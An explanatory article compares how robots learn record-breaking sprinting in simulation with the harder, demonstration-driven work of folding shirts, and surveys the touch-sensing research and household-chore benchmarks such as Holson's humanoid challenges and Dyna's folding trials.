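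### Why simulation works so well for this

Running and flipping suit simulation for several reasons. Engineers designed the robot, so they know its dimensions and masses and can measure its motors. A hard floor barely moves or changes shape when a foot lands on it, so friction and a few other numbers describe it well enough. Success is easy to score too, since the simulator has an exact record of the robot's speed, its posture and whether it has fallen. (Cloth and loose objects meet these conditions much less well, and the recipe works less well for them.)

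Falls in simulation also do no damage. A policy may need many thousands of them, more than a real humanoid could withstand. Guo Yijie, who leads the development of Tiangong Ultra, recalls that early on "Legs broke, waists broke". Even at the Games, robots crashed so often in testing that teams brought out backup machines while repair crews worked on the damaged ones.

### Motors, legs and heat

Running at record speed takes powerful legs as well as a good control policy. Honor's Lightning, the half-marathon winner, has joint motors with a peak torque of 400 newton-metres, an Honor engineer says in *Honor's Robot Smashes Human Record at World's Second Half-Marathon for Androids* (Liu and Hu, 2026). Its pump moves more than four litres of coolant a minute. The cooling technology came from Honor's smartphone division, according to The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon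 world record*.

Cooling matters because a motor's torque rises roughly in proportion to its electric current, while the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current. Doubling the torque therefore produces about four times the heat. That heat builds up over 50 minutes of running, and Han says engineers preparing for a half-marathon have to watch the hip joints in particular. Overloaded hips are much less of a concern in the 100 and 400 metres.

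Tiangong Ultra weighs 75 kilograms and can exceed 17 metres per second, according to Baptista. Its heavy legs made it slow to accelerate at first, but beyond about 10 metres per second it kept gaining speed while its rivals fell back. AsiaOne's *China's record robotic strides show the limits of human speed* (2026) reports that the developers prepared it for the Games by cutting weight from its torso and waist and improving its range of movement.

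Tiangong Ultra took more than 50 steps in its first record run, against Usain Bolt's 41 in 2009, so it won with shorter, quicker steps. Park Suhan, a robotics professor at Kwangwoon University in South Korea, thinks the gait reflects what the motors do best rather than an attempt to imitate human sprinters. Matt Bundle, a biomechanics expert at the University of Montana, points out that the robot held its speed to the end, while even the best human sprinters slow down in the last 20 metres.

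Unitree's "Superman" robot reaches 12.66 metres per second in a company video, just above the fastest speed any human has run, according to Sayers (2026), in *China's New 'Superman' Robot Is A Back-Flipping, Record-Breaking Powerhouse*. Several companies built fast robots in one year, which fits the view that the records are mainly due to better hardware. Alan Fern made the same point to Smithsonian magazine after the half-marathon. That seems right for the sprinters, whose training method was several years old, but less so for OmniXtreme, which runs on a commercially available robot and owes its results mainly to better training.

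### Stopping from 11.6 metres per second

The crashes at the finish line in Beijing show how a reward shapes what a robot learns. At 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, the average speed was about 11.6 metres per second. Friction with the track can slow a runner by at most μg, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The shortest possible stopping distance from speed v is therefore

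d = v² / (2μg)

With μ = 0.8, a reasonable value for rubber soles on a dry track, the minimum distance is 134 / 15.7, or about 8.5 metres. The robot's mass cancels out, so making it lighter doesn't shorten the distance. From 17 metres per second, the minimum is about 18 metres.

A real robot would need more room than this. To stop in the minimum distance without toppling forwards, it would have to lean back and plant its feet about 70 centimetres ahead of its body, if its centre of mass is 90 centimetres up. At 11.6 metres per second, a 75-kilogram robot has about 5,000 joules of kinetic energy, and stopping in that distance takes about a second and a half. Its legs would therefore have to absorb more than 3 kilowatts on average, in sudden loads of the kind that tripped the cut-outs in the OmniXtreme tests. A lighter robot would have less energy to absorb.

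Suppose the reward is forward speed and each simulated run ends at 100 metres. Nothing that happens after the finish line changes the total reward J, and slowing down before the line reduces it. The best policy therefore crosses the line at full speed, in whatever posture is fastest, and has not been trained to stop. Engineers could fix this by continuing the simulation past the line and rewarding the robot for coming to a standstill.

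Liao and colleagues do something similar to guide a walking robot to a chosen spot. Their formula penalises distance from the target while the robot is far away and shifts the penalty to speed as it gets close, so the robot stops when it arrives.

The reward was not the only cause of the crashes. Baptista describes a crash mat just beyond a short run-off area. If that area was shorter than 8.5 metres, no policy could have stopped the robot in time, given the surface's grip. Guo, however, treats braking as a problem with the robot and expects later versions to weigh less, brake harder and hold a safer posture.

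### What the records establish

A robot that runs 100 metres in 8.64 seconds has motors that deliver great power at high joint speeds, and a policy that keeps it balanced through more than 50 landings less than a fifth of a second apart. The simulator must have modelled the robot's body and its contact with the track accurately enough for the policy to work on the real machine. The half-marathon is evidence that motors and joints can run for 50 minutes without overheating or wearing out. Robots lacked these abilities a few years ago.

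The records show what robots can do on a task that the engineers knew in advance and could turn into a training reward. In Syracuse University's *A Robot Broke the Half-Marathon World Record. What Comes Next?* (2026), Zhenyu Gan, who studies legged locomotion, credits the year's progress to better energy efficiency, control and body design, "especially with a known benchmark". The teams had a year to fit all three to a fixed distance on a prepared course.

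## Why is folding a shirt harder for a robot than running?

A team that trains a robot to sprint has measured the robot's body, can count on a floor that hardly moves, and scores the result with a stopwatch. Folding a shirt from a laundry basket gives the team much less to rely on. In *ViVa* (2026), a study of robot learning, the robot has 300 seconds to take the shirt out of the basket, flatten it on a table, fold the sleeves and sides inward, fold the shirt lengthwise and across, and put it back in the basket. The result must be neat.

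Robots can now fold shirts. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) calls the task mundane, although it seemed basically impossible five years ago. But robots learn to fold shirts by different methods than they learn to run. The first reason is that a shirt is hard to describe.

### Thousands of points and no sensors

A humanoid with 30 joints has 30 joint angles and 30 joint velocities. About a dozen more numbers describe the height, tilt and motion of its body, so some 70 numbers contain almost all the information a running policy needs. The robot's own sensors supply most of them.

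If you marked a point on every square centimetre of a T-shirt, the front and back would have roughly 3,500 points each. Each point has three coordinates, so describing the shirt's position would take about 21,000 numbers, before counting velocities. Cotton resists stretching, so the points can't all move independently, but it bends almost anywhere. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who published a list of 15 household challenges for robots in September 2025, compares a towel, which can bunch up in countless ways, with a wooden block, which can rest on any of six sides.

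A crumpled shirt is also mostly hidden from view. A camera sees only the outer folds, and the collar may be somewhere inside. A Substack essay by timyc, *What Humanoid Robots Can't Grasp*, points out that a walking robot depends mainly on facts about itself, which its internal sensors measure, whereas a grasping robot also needs facts about an object that has no sensors.

A shirt changes shape each time the robot touches it, which changes the problem the robot has to solve. Pulling one corner towards the table's edge may straighten a sleeve but bury the hem. Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI that dancing is simpler because "the floor doesn't do anything".

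Some robots deal with hidden parts by moving the shirt until they can see more. *Reactive In-Air Clothing Manipulation with Confidence-Aware Dense Correspondence and Visuotactile Affordance* (2025) describes a robot that holds a garment in the air and estimates which part each visible spot belongs to, such as a shoulder or the bottom hem, along with its confidence in each estimate. If its confidence is too low, it turns the garment 30 degrees and looks again. If that fails, it grabs a low point that looks easy to hold, so that the cloth hangs differently.

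Much of the difficulty of folding a shirt comes from starting with it crumpled. *SARM* (2025) splits T-shirt folding into three tests: moving the shirt from a box to the table, folding it once it is flat, and doing the whole job from a crumpled start. A policy that copied only the quicker human demonstrations still failed the third test.

### Grasps that slip

Suppose the robot pinches the shirt between two fingers and lifts. Friction acts on both sides of the cloth, so the grip holds as long as

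load ≤ 2 μ N

where N is the squeezing force and μ is the friction coefficient. A 150-gram T-shirt weighs about 1.5 newtons. With μ = 0.5, a squeeze of 1.5 newtons is just enough. If the shirt snags on another one in the basket and the load doubles, the same squeeze lets go. A small error in force therefore doesn't produce a slightly worse lift. It produces no lift.

Some steps in folding a shirt require the robot to let the cloth slip in a controlled way, so it can't squeeze hard all the time. One way to find a shirt's corner is to pinch the hem and slide along it, loosely enough for the cloth to move and firmly enough not to drop it.

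Position errors matter just as much. T-shirt fabric is less than a millimetre thick, so a fingertip that stops slightly too high misses it, and one that goes slightly too low picks up both the front and back of the shirt. *ALOE* (2026), a study that trains robots to fold laundry, lists both failures. A robot that picks up two layers may not detect the mistake until several folds later, when it has to start again.

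A running robot's feet also make and break contact with the floor, and they slip. But a running gait repeats several times a second, so a policy handles nearly the same landing each time, and a foot that lands a centimetre out of place doesn't change the floor for the next step. When a robot folds a shirt, each fold starts from the shape the previous one left, including any error.

Much of a grasp is also hidden from view, because the fingers cover the cloth as they close on it. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* gives the example of finding one shirt in a crammed gym bag, which a person does by feeling for texture, shape and resistance, without taking everything out to look.

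### Scoring a neat fold

Neatness has no exact measure like a sprinter's speed, so researchers use substitutes. In *FoldBack* (2026), a garment counts as folded if the robot completes every stage and the final shape overlaps the target well enough:

overlap = area shared by garment and target / area covered by either one

A fold passes if it scores at least 0.80. A garment that covers the whole target and spills over by a quarter of the target's area scores exactly 0.80. A twisted sleeve inside the fold doesn't lower the score either. A person who checks a few dozen trials can tolerate these flaws, but reinforcement learning finds whatever earns the most reward, as it did with the sprinter that ran with its arms in front of its face. A policy trained on this formula might learn to make rectangles with crumpled insides.

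The reward for folding a shirt also comes too late to guide early learning. A simulated runner that falls after two metres scores higher than one that falls after one metre, so the algorithm can learn even from clumsy early attempts. A robot that moves its arms at random above a shirt will practically never fold it, so almost every attempt scores zero and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce.

ALOE adds hand-written scoring rules. The robot loses one point at each step until it finishes a neat fold. It loses more for an empty grasp, grabbing several layers, shaking the shirt repeatedly, folding before flattening, flattening again halfway through folding, hitting the table, or running out of time. A person or another program has to detect each of these events, and somebody would have to write a new list for making a bed. SARM instead trains a second model to estimate how far the folding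 has got, then gives more weight in training to the parts of the demonstrations that make progress.

### Copying people

A robot could practice folding in simulation, but cloth takes much more computation to simulate than a robot made of 30 rigid parts. Any two of the shirt's 7,000 points might touch as it crumples, which makes about 24.5 million pairs. Software can rule out most of them quickly, but it has to keep checking as the shirt moves. The simulated friction and stiffness also have to match a real fabric, and a worn cotton T-shirt behaves differently from a new polyester one. Researchers do simulate clothes, and *DexGarmentLab* (2025) contains 317 pairs of virtual trousers, but training robots to handle real laundry still relies heavily on recordings of people.

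To make the recordings, a person teleoperates the robot, usually by moving a matching pair of arms or wearing a virtual-reality headset. This is slow. *ARM* (2026), a study of towel folding, uses 972 recorded attempts totaling 20 hours. Together, the 4,096 simulated robots in the walking experiment described earlier gather 20 hours of practice in less than 18 simulated seconds.

Imitation learning turns the recordings into a policy. At each recorded moment there is an observation o, made up of the camera images and the robot's joint angles, and the command a that the person gave. The policy π, with settings θ, looks at o and proposes a command of its own. Training adjusts θ to make the average difference as small as possible:

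L(θ) = average of | π_θ(o) − a |

If, at a given moment, the person moved an elbow to 0.50 radians and the policy proposes 0.46, the difference adds 0.04 to the total error. The formula has no term for the shirt. Training this way avoids having to score neatness, but it rewards the policy for moving as the person did, whether or not the shirt ends up folded.

People also fold the same shirt in different ways. If half of the demonstrations begin with the left sleeve and half with the right, a policy that averages them will reach for the middle of the shirt, where no demonstrator reached. *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (Yang, Tangri and colleagues, 2026) uses a common method called Action Chunking with Transformers. During training, this method compresses the style of each demonstration into 32 numbers, so the network can treat left-first and right-first folding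 as separate. An extra term in the loss stops those numbers from storing the demonstrated actions.

The same method predicts an action chunk, in this case 19 consecutive commands, instead of one command at a time. The robot computes a new chunk at every step and blends the overlapping predictions, which smooths out jitter.

### How small errors accumulate

Suppose a policy makes a serious mistake at any given step with probability ε. Suppose also that the mistake puts the shirt into a state that no demonstration covers, so the policy doesn't know how to recover. The chance of getting through T steps is then

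P = (1 − ε)^T

A one-minute fold at 30 commands a second has 1,800 steps. Even if the chance of a mistake at each step, ε, is only one in a thousand, the chance of finishing without a mistake, P, is about 17 percent. A mistake spoils all the steps after it, so the expected number of spoiled steps in a task of T steps can be as high as about ε T² / 2, and doubling the length of the task can quadruple that number.

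Carrying out commands in chunks reduces the number of separate decisions. If the robot carries out 50 commands before it decides again, the same fold takes 36 decisions. Even with a one percent chance of a mistake at each, it finishes without a mistake about 70 percent of the time. But the robot doesn't react to anything that goes wrong in the middle of a chunk.

The more direct remedy is to show the policy how to recover from mistakes. Of the 972 towel recordings in ARM, 163 are corrections that show how to recover from the kinds of trouble the policy gets into. FoldBack's robot checks whether each grasp worked and, if it didn't, goes back and repairs its plan. A running policy gets this experience automatically in simulation, where it recovers from thousands of its own stumbles before it reaches a real track.

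### Vision-language-action models

A policy trained only on 20 hours of towel data learns nothing about other objects. A vision-language-action model has broader training. Developers start with a large neural network that has already learned from text and images, so it can recognise a sleeve or a teapot. They add a part that outputs robot movements and train the whole model on demonstrations of many different tasks. Then they fine-tune it, which means training it a little more, on demonstrations of the task they want. In use, the model receives camera images, the robot's joint angles and an instruction. In ALOE the instruction is "Fold the t-shirt", and the model commands both arms with 14 numbers per step.

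Many of these models use flow matching, the method that OmniXtreme used for backflips. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, give the equations. Training takes a demonstrated chunk A and mixes it with random noise ε (a different quantity from the error rate above):

x = (1 − τ) A + τ ε

The number τ runs from 0, which is the clean chunk, to 1, which is pure noise. The network v sees the mixture, τ and the observation o, and has to predict the direction from the chunk to the noise:

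L = average of ( v(x, τ, o) − (ε − A) )²

Suppose that for a single joint the demonstrated command is A = 0.3, the noise is ε = 1.1, and the two are mixed equally (τ = 0.5). The mixture is 0.7, and the correct direction, from command to noise, is 0.8. Moving back from 0.7 by half of 0.8 recovers the demonstrated command, 0.3. On the robot there is no demonstrated command, so the model starts with pure noise. It takes ten small steps backwards along its own predictions to get a chunk of 50 commands. Different noise can lead to different chunks, so the model can produce commands for the left sleeve or the right one rather than a compromise between them.

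Robot demonstrations matter as much as knowledge learned from text and images. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, reports in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) that its fine-tuned π0.6 model succeeded in 52 percent of attempts on average at Holson's challenges. A vision-language model with the same fine-tuning but no earlier training on robot data never succeeded.

### Brooks's argument about touch

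In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Rodney Brooks argues that humanoids trained on video and recorded motion will not learn to use their hands as people do, because that training leaves out the most important data.

Brooks argues that speech recognition, image labelling and language models worked because engineers first put the data into a form that suited each problem, although people often credit their success to networks learning everything. Speech systems receive sound cut into frames of about 25 milliseconds and sorted by frequency. Image networks copy a structure that biologists found in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Language models receive text cut into words and parts of words. Engineers could do this because people had long had ways to record and transmit sound, images and language, but nobody has a comparable way to record, store and play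 back touch.

The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, roughly 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. They come in four types, which differ in how fast they adapt and how large an area they cover. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Sensors in the muscles and tendons measure stretch and force.

Brooks supports this with two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, though she can still feel the rest of her hand. She fails several times to pick up a match, fumbles to turn it around, and takes about four times as long.

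Tesla and the humanoid maker Figure both said they would train robots on video of people doing chores. Brooks concludes that they are collecting the wrong data, and predicts that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

The films show someone who learned to use her fingers with touch and then lost it. A machine that never had touch might learn to use other clues, as a reader objected under Brooks's essay, and an experiment with robots supports this. *FELT* (2026) compares three policies on four tasks, with 20 attempts at each. A policy with cameras and touch succeeded in 63 percent of attempts on average, and one that had only ever had cameras succeeded in 45 percent. When the researchers replaced the first policy's touch signal with zeros, much like numbing its fingers, its success fell to 36 percent, below that of the policy that had never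 had touch. Touch did help, but the comparison with numbed fingers probably exaggerates how much a robot needs it.

Another reader pointed to Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and lives independently. Brooks answers that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that humanoid makers promise robots that can do every manual job. By that standard, Brooks is probably right about current robots, but a robot could fall well short of it and still fold laundry.

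### What cameras can do alone

The strongest counterexamples are robots that do delicate work without a sense of touch. Holson expected his challenges to last a year or more, but Physical Intelligence's robots did most of them within about three months, including spreading peanut butter, using a key and turning a sock inside out. Scientific American counts 11 of the 15 as completed and Understanding AI counts 10. The difference probably comes from the orange task, in which the robot broke the rules by peeling the orange with a metal tool.

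Holson told Scientific American in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he had "wildly underestimated" robots that rely on cameras. He had assumed that robots would need force sensors to use the key and spread the peanut butter. But the robots have cameras on their wrists, close to the fingers, and can judge force by how much the rubber fingertips, the knife or the bread deforms.

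The result weakens Brooks's claim that such robots will not learn the tasks, but the robots were slow and unreliable. Understanding AI reports that they took four to ten times as long as a person on nearly all the tasks. Training a robot to turn the sock inside out took 176 successful demonstrations, about eight hours of data. Holson expects a different table, lamp or sock might make a robot fail.

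Shirts are also relatively easy to fold using cameras. In a passage that Brooks quotes with approval, Holson said that folding towels and T-shirts needs no finger sensing, because the robot can see its grip and a precision of one to three centimetres is enough. Physical Intelligence's robot folded an inside-out T-shirt, but it could not turn an inside-out dress shirt the right way because its gripper was too wide to fit in the sleeve.

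### Policies with and without touch

Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested directly whether touch helps robots. Yang, Tangri and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute fitted a gripper with two cheap pads that each measure pressure at 512 points. They trained policies on the same demonstrations with and without the pads, and with and without a wrist camera. All the policies also had scene cameras.

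| Task | No wrist camera, no touch | No wrist camera, touch | Wrist camera, no touch | Wrist camera, touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a marker out of an opaque bag | 22% | 82% | 50% | 72% |
| Insert a plug | 15% | 47% | 33% | 50% |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 22% | 72% | 47% | 65% |
| Insert a straw in a lid | – | – | 43% | 65% |
| Place a rigid block | – | – | 60% | 60% |

Each figure comes from 60 attempts, except for the block, which had 25. The wrist camera helped a lot on its own, which fits Holson's explanation of how robots judge force by sight. Touch helped more than the wrist camera on the three tasks that allow a direct comparison, though the difference on the plug could be chance. Touch made no difference to placing a block, where the cameras could see nearly everything. The largest gain was on the bag, the task most like finding a shirt in a full basket.

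In the wiping task, touch helped the robot both pick up the eraser and finish wiping. Without a wrist camera, it picked up the eraser in 23 of 60 attempts by sight alone and in 48 of 60 with touch. It then finished wiping in 13 of those 23 attempts by sight alone and in 43 of those 48 with touch. Yang, Tangri and colleagues used one robot and trained each policy once, so the gains might differ on another robot.

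Other teams also found large gains from touch. In *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision–Tactile–Language–Action Models* (2026), a general-purpose OpenAI model controlled a robot that had to insert a tube into a hole. The robot succeeded 99 percent of the time when the model had touch data and 31 percent when it didn't. With touch data, the model tried new angles after a blocked attempt instead of pushing again in almost the same way, as it did without touch.

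Adding a touch sensor doesn't always help. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) compares two experiments with the same model of robot hand. In one, a robot had to turn a knob, move a pan and add salt. Its fingers blocked the view of the salt, so touch raised success on that step from 15 percent of attempts to 75 percent. In the other, giving touch data to a policy that controlled both arm and hand lowered success from 95 percent to 82 percent. The survey concludes that touch helps when the next move depends on a contact that cameras can't see, and can hurt when the policy mainly has to decide where to reach.

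How the policy uses touch also matters. On three of the tasks in *VT-WAM* (2026), a model with only cameras succeeded 37 percent of the time, and a model that also received touch as an input succeeded 33 percent of the time. A model that received touch and learned to predict how the contact would change succeeded 82 percent of the time. These comparisons mostly come from teams that develop touch methods, and many use 20 attempts per task, so the direction of the results is more reliable than their exact size.

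### Recording touch and practising it

Brooks's point that nobody stores touch data was largely right in 2025, but researchers have begun to store it. *TouchScale* (2026) contains 500 hours of human vision and touch data. Training a robot model on it before the usual robot demonstrations raised average success on four real tasks from 22.5 percent to 57.5 percent.

Touch sensors may be more useful for training a robot than for running it. Yang, Wang and colleagues trained one model with touch sensors, then trained a second, camera-only model to copy the first one's movements. On four real tasks, with 20 attempts at each, an ordinary camera-only model succeeded 50 percent of the time, the model with touch sensors 76 percent, and the camera-only copy 72.5 percent. This supports Brooks's point about data but counts against the idea that every robot needs a hand that can feel. That would be convenient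 for robot makers, since Holson describes touch sensors as delicate, expensive and far behind cameras.

Better touch sensors can still do some things that cameras can't. In *Learning Bimanual Cloth Manipulation with Vision-based Tactile Sensing via Single Robotic Arm* (2026), a gripper slides along the edge of a cloth using only images from sensors in its fingertips. Two small controllers keep the edge centred and straight under the fingers. The researchers tested the gripper on seven fabrics, both flat and crumpled.

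Robot hands can also practise in simulation, as running robots do. *TactileLab* (2026) simulates fingertips that sense sideways forces as well as pressure. Policies given these detailed signals learned to handle an object within the hand faster than policies given simpler contact readings, and performed better. In *TacCoRL* (2026), a model first learned from simulated and real demonstrations, then improved by trial and error in simulation. It succeeded 72.5 percent of the time on four real two-handed tasks, compared with 50 percent for the baseline. But simulating a fingertip's contact with a held object is a much smaller problem than simulating a whole shirt.

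### Moravec's paradox

Roboticists often use Moravec's paradox to explain why chores are hard for robots. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in 1988 that it is comparatively easy to make a computer play draughts as well as an adult, and difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) traces the idea to the early 1970s, when programs could reason about as well as first-year university students but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. He attributes the gap to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has organised large parts of the brain for these abilities. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people are not very good at it and machines can catch up easily.

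The age of a skill may explain why people misjudge its difficulty, since they do the old ones without effort, but it doesn't explain why folding is harder than running. Moravec counts moving among the old, difficult skills, and two-legged running is far older than cloth. If age determined difficulty, running should be harder for robots than folding, yet robots beat the best human sprinters while still learning to fold shirts.

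*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) gives a more careful version of the evolutionary argument, in which a skill is hard for machines to match only if it is old and mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction. Running and grasping both meet those conditions, but they differ in how much training data is available. Erdil adds that machines catch up sooner where they can train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. Simulation provides that much practice for running, while folding still depends on hours of human demonstrations. Physical Intelligence also attributes the paradox to scarce data. The company has a commercial interest in this explanation because it sells models trained on robot data, but its own model failed without such training, which supports the explanation.

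Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, doubts that Moravec's paradox is a real pattern. His *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) argues that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers talk about tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse, and ignore the many that are easy or hard for both. Narayanan also warns that the paradox gives false comfort about robots. Computer vision was a standard example of a task that is hard for machines until deep learning greatly improved it around 2012. A fast and accurate simulator for cloth, or a much larger collection of recorded touch data, could make laundry easier for robots in the same way.

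## How well do robots do laundry and other chores today?

Benjie Holson wrote his household challenges because the first World Humanoid Robot Games, in 2025, had disappointed him. He argued that people want robots to do their chores more than they want to see them box. *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, posted that September, listed five events with three tasks each, and Holson filmed himself doing the tasks. To win a medal, a team had to submit an uncut, normal-speed video of a general-purpose robot doing the task autonomously. The robot could have wheels and could take up to ten times as long as Holson had.

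Holson wanted tasks slightly too hard for robots that learn from recorded demonstrations. At the time, these robots did little with their fingers except open and close them. The table shows who had completed each task by January 2026.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob: IHMC Robotics, in 18 seconds | Self-closing push door with a lever: nobody | Self-closing pull door with a lever: Physical Intelligence |
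| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: Physical Intelligence | Turn a sock inside out: Physical Intelligence | Hang up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out: nobody |
| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels: Physical Intelligence | Make a peanut butter sandwich: Physical Intelligence | Use a key: Physical Intelligence, from an easier start |
| Fingertips | Roll matched socks: Sunday Robotics | Use a dog-waste bag: Physical Intelligence | Peel an orange without tools: nobody |
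| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a wet sponge: Physical Intelligence | Clean peanut butter off its own gripper: Physical Intelligence | Wash a greasy pan: Physical Intelligence |

Physical Intelligence published its ten successes on 22 December 2025. Its task with a key was easier than the one Holson set. In Holson's version, someone drops a keyring into the robot's hand and the robot has to find and align the right key in that hand, whereas the company's robot picked the key up from a table.

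Only 52 percent of attempts succeeded, but the average attempt got 72 percent of the way through the task. If a success counts as 100 percent progress, the failed attempts averaged about 42 percent, so a failure often leaves a half-done job for someone to clear up. Physical Intelligence explains in another post that demonstrations alone easily produce a robot that works half of the time, but that getting from there to one that works every time is very hard. The company didn't do everything it could to raise the success rate on Holson's tasks, so its methods could probably do better than 52 percent.

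Nearly all the tasks took robots four to ten times as long as a person needs, which only just fits Holson's limit. The inside-out T-shirt took about twenty times as long, according to *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey by Rivière and Denain (2026) for the research institute Epoch AI. That would exceed the limit unless Holson folds slowly, but he didn't list the task as unclaimed.

Physical Intelligence calls the exercise a good test of generalist capability because an outsider chose the tasks. That made the selection fair, but engineers recorded new demonstrations for each task and fine-tuned the model on them. A robot with general-purpose capability would have to make the sandwich without that preparation. The results are better evidence of how much recording it takes to teach a robot a new chore. That had fallen to under nine hours in most cases, for a robot that then succeeds about half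 the time.

A Chinese company, whose name English reports translate as Star Motion Era or Star Moving Era, has since claimed better results on three of the tasks. GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) dates the claim to 10 April. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* gives the times:

- The robot peeled an orange by hand in 1 minute 47 seconds, compared with 2 minutes 46 seconds for Physical Intelligence's robot with a metal tool.
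- It used the key in 49 seconds, compared with 66.
- It turned the sock in 64 seconds after training on 120 samples, compared with 176.

The orange is the most important result because nobody had won that medal by January. But the company reported the figures itself, and a time for one run doesn't show how often the robot succeeds.

### Holson's harder list

In January 2026 Holson published fifteen more tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics: Part II*.

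| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs | Catch a thrown egg | Fry an egg sunny side up and plate it | Separate the yolk using the shell |
| Tools | Clean up a large ketchup spill with a sponge | Hammer a nail flush with the wood | Wind up a yo-yo and throw it |
| Bedroom | Make a bed | Put on a fitted sheet | Put on a duvet cover |
| Fingertips | Open a granola bar | Turn to page 67 of a paperback while holding it | Deal, sort and lay down a poker hand |
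| Whole body | Carry a coffee table through a door with a person | Take out the trash | Get into a car and buckle up |

The egg, the hammer and the yo-yo require fast movement, which nothing on the first list did. Holson allows no residue in the ketchup task because readers had complained that the robots in the cleaning videos waved a sponge around without cleaning much. He also stopped asking for videos at normal speed, joking that it was impossible to get robot companies to post them.

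In early September 2026, more than seven months after this list appeared, Understanding AI could find no announced solution to any of its tasks, whereas most of the first list had been solved within three months. The new tasks are harder, but companies may also have less to gain from a second round of publicity.

Robots look closest to managing bed-making. Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* describes two of the company's humanoids resetting a bedroom in under two minutes. They opened a door, hung up clothes, pressed a bin's foot pedal while balancing on one leg, and spread and smoothed a comforter from opposite sides of the bed. Both ran the same policy, and each judged what the other was doing only from camera images. Figure doesn't mention the top sheet, bottom sheet and decorative pillows that Holson's task also requires, and it gives no success rate.

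Robots seem further from being able to hammer nails well. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress* (2026) reports that robots at the Beijing Games struggled with this task while others broke sprint records.

### Laundry from basket to drawer

Fung would use laundry to judge whether humanoids are ready for everyday life. According to a reader of Holson's first post, doing the whole job would require a robot to find the children's socks around the house, sort the clothes by temperature, load the washer, add detergent and choose a cycle. It would then have to move the load to the dryer, empty the lint screen, fold everything and put each garment in its owner's drawer. It would also have to handle a leaking washer or an unbalanced load.

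Companies have shown many of these steps, mostly one at a time and on different robots. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model, released in 2025, controlled a robot that picked up clothes and put them in a laundry basket. In July 2025, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, posted a video of a Figure 02 humanoid loading the washer in his laundry room. The robot took clothes one by one from a small hamper, according to New Equipment Digest's *Another Robot Wants to Do Your Laundry* (2025). It did not yet choose a wash cycle or decide which buttons to press, Digital Trends notes.

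A robot running Physical Intelligence's earlier π0 model unloaded a dryer. Figure's bedroom robots draped a garment over a coat tree, but by January 2026 no robot had met Holson's standard of putting a dress shirt on a hanger and fastening a button. At the Beijing Games, Galbot's robot did the washing, hung it up and folded clothes in one run. That was more of these steps in sequence than any of the company videos showed, though the flat it worked in had been set up for the contest.

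The evidence is thinnest for sorting laundry and putting it away. Weave Robotics, an American start-up, advertises sorting as a feature of its Isaac 1 home robot, but that is a marketing claim, not a measured result. The published success rates don't cover putting clothes away, because a garment counts as done once the robot has folded it.

### Folding all day in a prepared place

Laundry folding has by far the best data. Most of the figures below come from Rivière and Denain's survey, which relies largely on companies' own reports.

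| Company | What the robot folded | Success | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence | T-shirts and shorts | 95% | Not given |
| Physical Intelligence | Harder items, such as jeans | 75% | At least ten times a person's time for jeans |
| Figure | Towels | Not published | About five times a person's time |
| Dyna Robotics | More than 850 napkins in 24 hours | 99.4% | About 60% of human speed |
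| Dyna Robotics | More than 200,000 towels in three months | 99% accepted | Not given |

Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* describes what the company says was the first time a humanoid with fingered hands folded laundry autonomously using a single neural network. The model had previously turned packages over in a warehouse setting, and Figure changed only the training data. The robot picked towels from a mixed pile and put back the extras when it grabbed several at once.

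Dyna's results are most informative about reliability. Its robot folded 850 napkins in 24 hours without human intervention. The speed is harder to interpret, since the robot averaged one napkin every 102 seconds. If that is 60 percent of human speed, a person would need about a minute per napkin, which seems slow unless the fold was elaborate.

The robot folded the towels as paid work for ten commercial clients of a company called Monster Laundry. A 99 percent acceptance rate still means about 2,000 rejected towels, which someone has to catch and refold, but a laundry can plan for that. It can also give the robot the same few kinds of towel all day, which a family can't.

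Robohorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a robot using Physical Intelligence's model ran autonomously 92 percent of the time in a commercial trial at one partner's site. At that rate, it would need a person's help for nearly five minutes of every hour. One remote operator could in principle look after about twelve such robots, if they never needed help at the same moment. That might make a good business, but the robots would still depend on a person. In a warehouse trial with another partner, Ultra Robotics, the model packaged 165 products an hour, or one every 22 seconds, with little human intervention.

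### Kitchens, plants and bins

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain rated six household tasks on a five-step scale from early research to production, and none had reached the pilot or production stage. Folding basic laundry and tidying a bedroom were rated highest, at the middle step, "validated in lab". Cleaning a kitchen, watering plants and taking out the trash were one step lower, and cooking simple meals was at the bottom.

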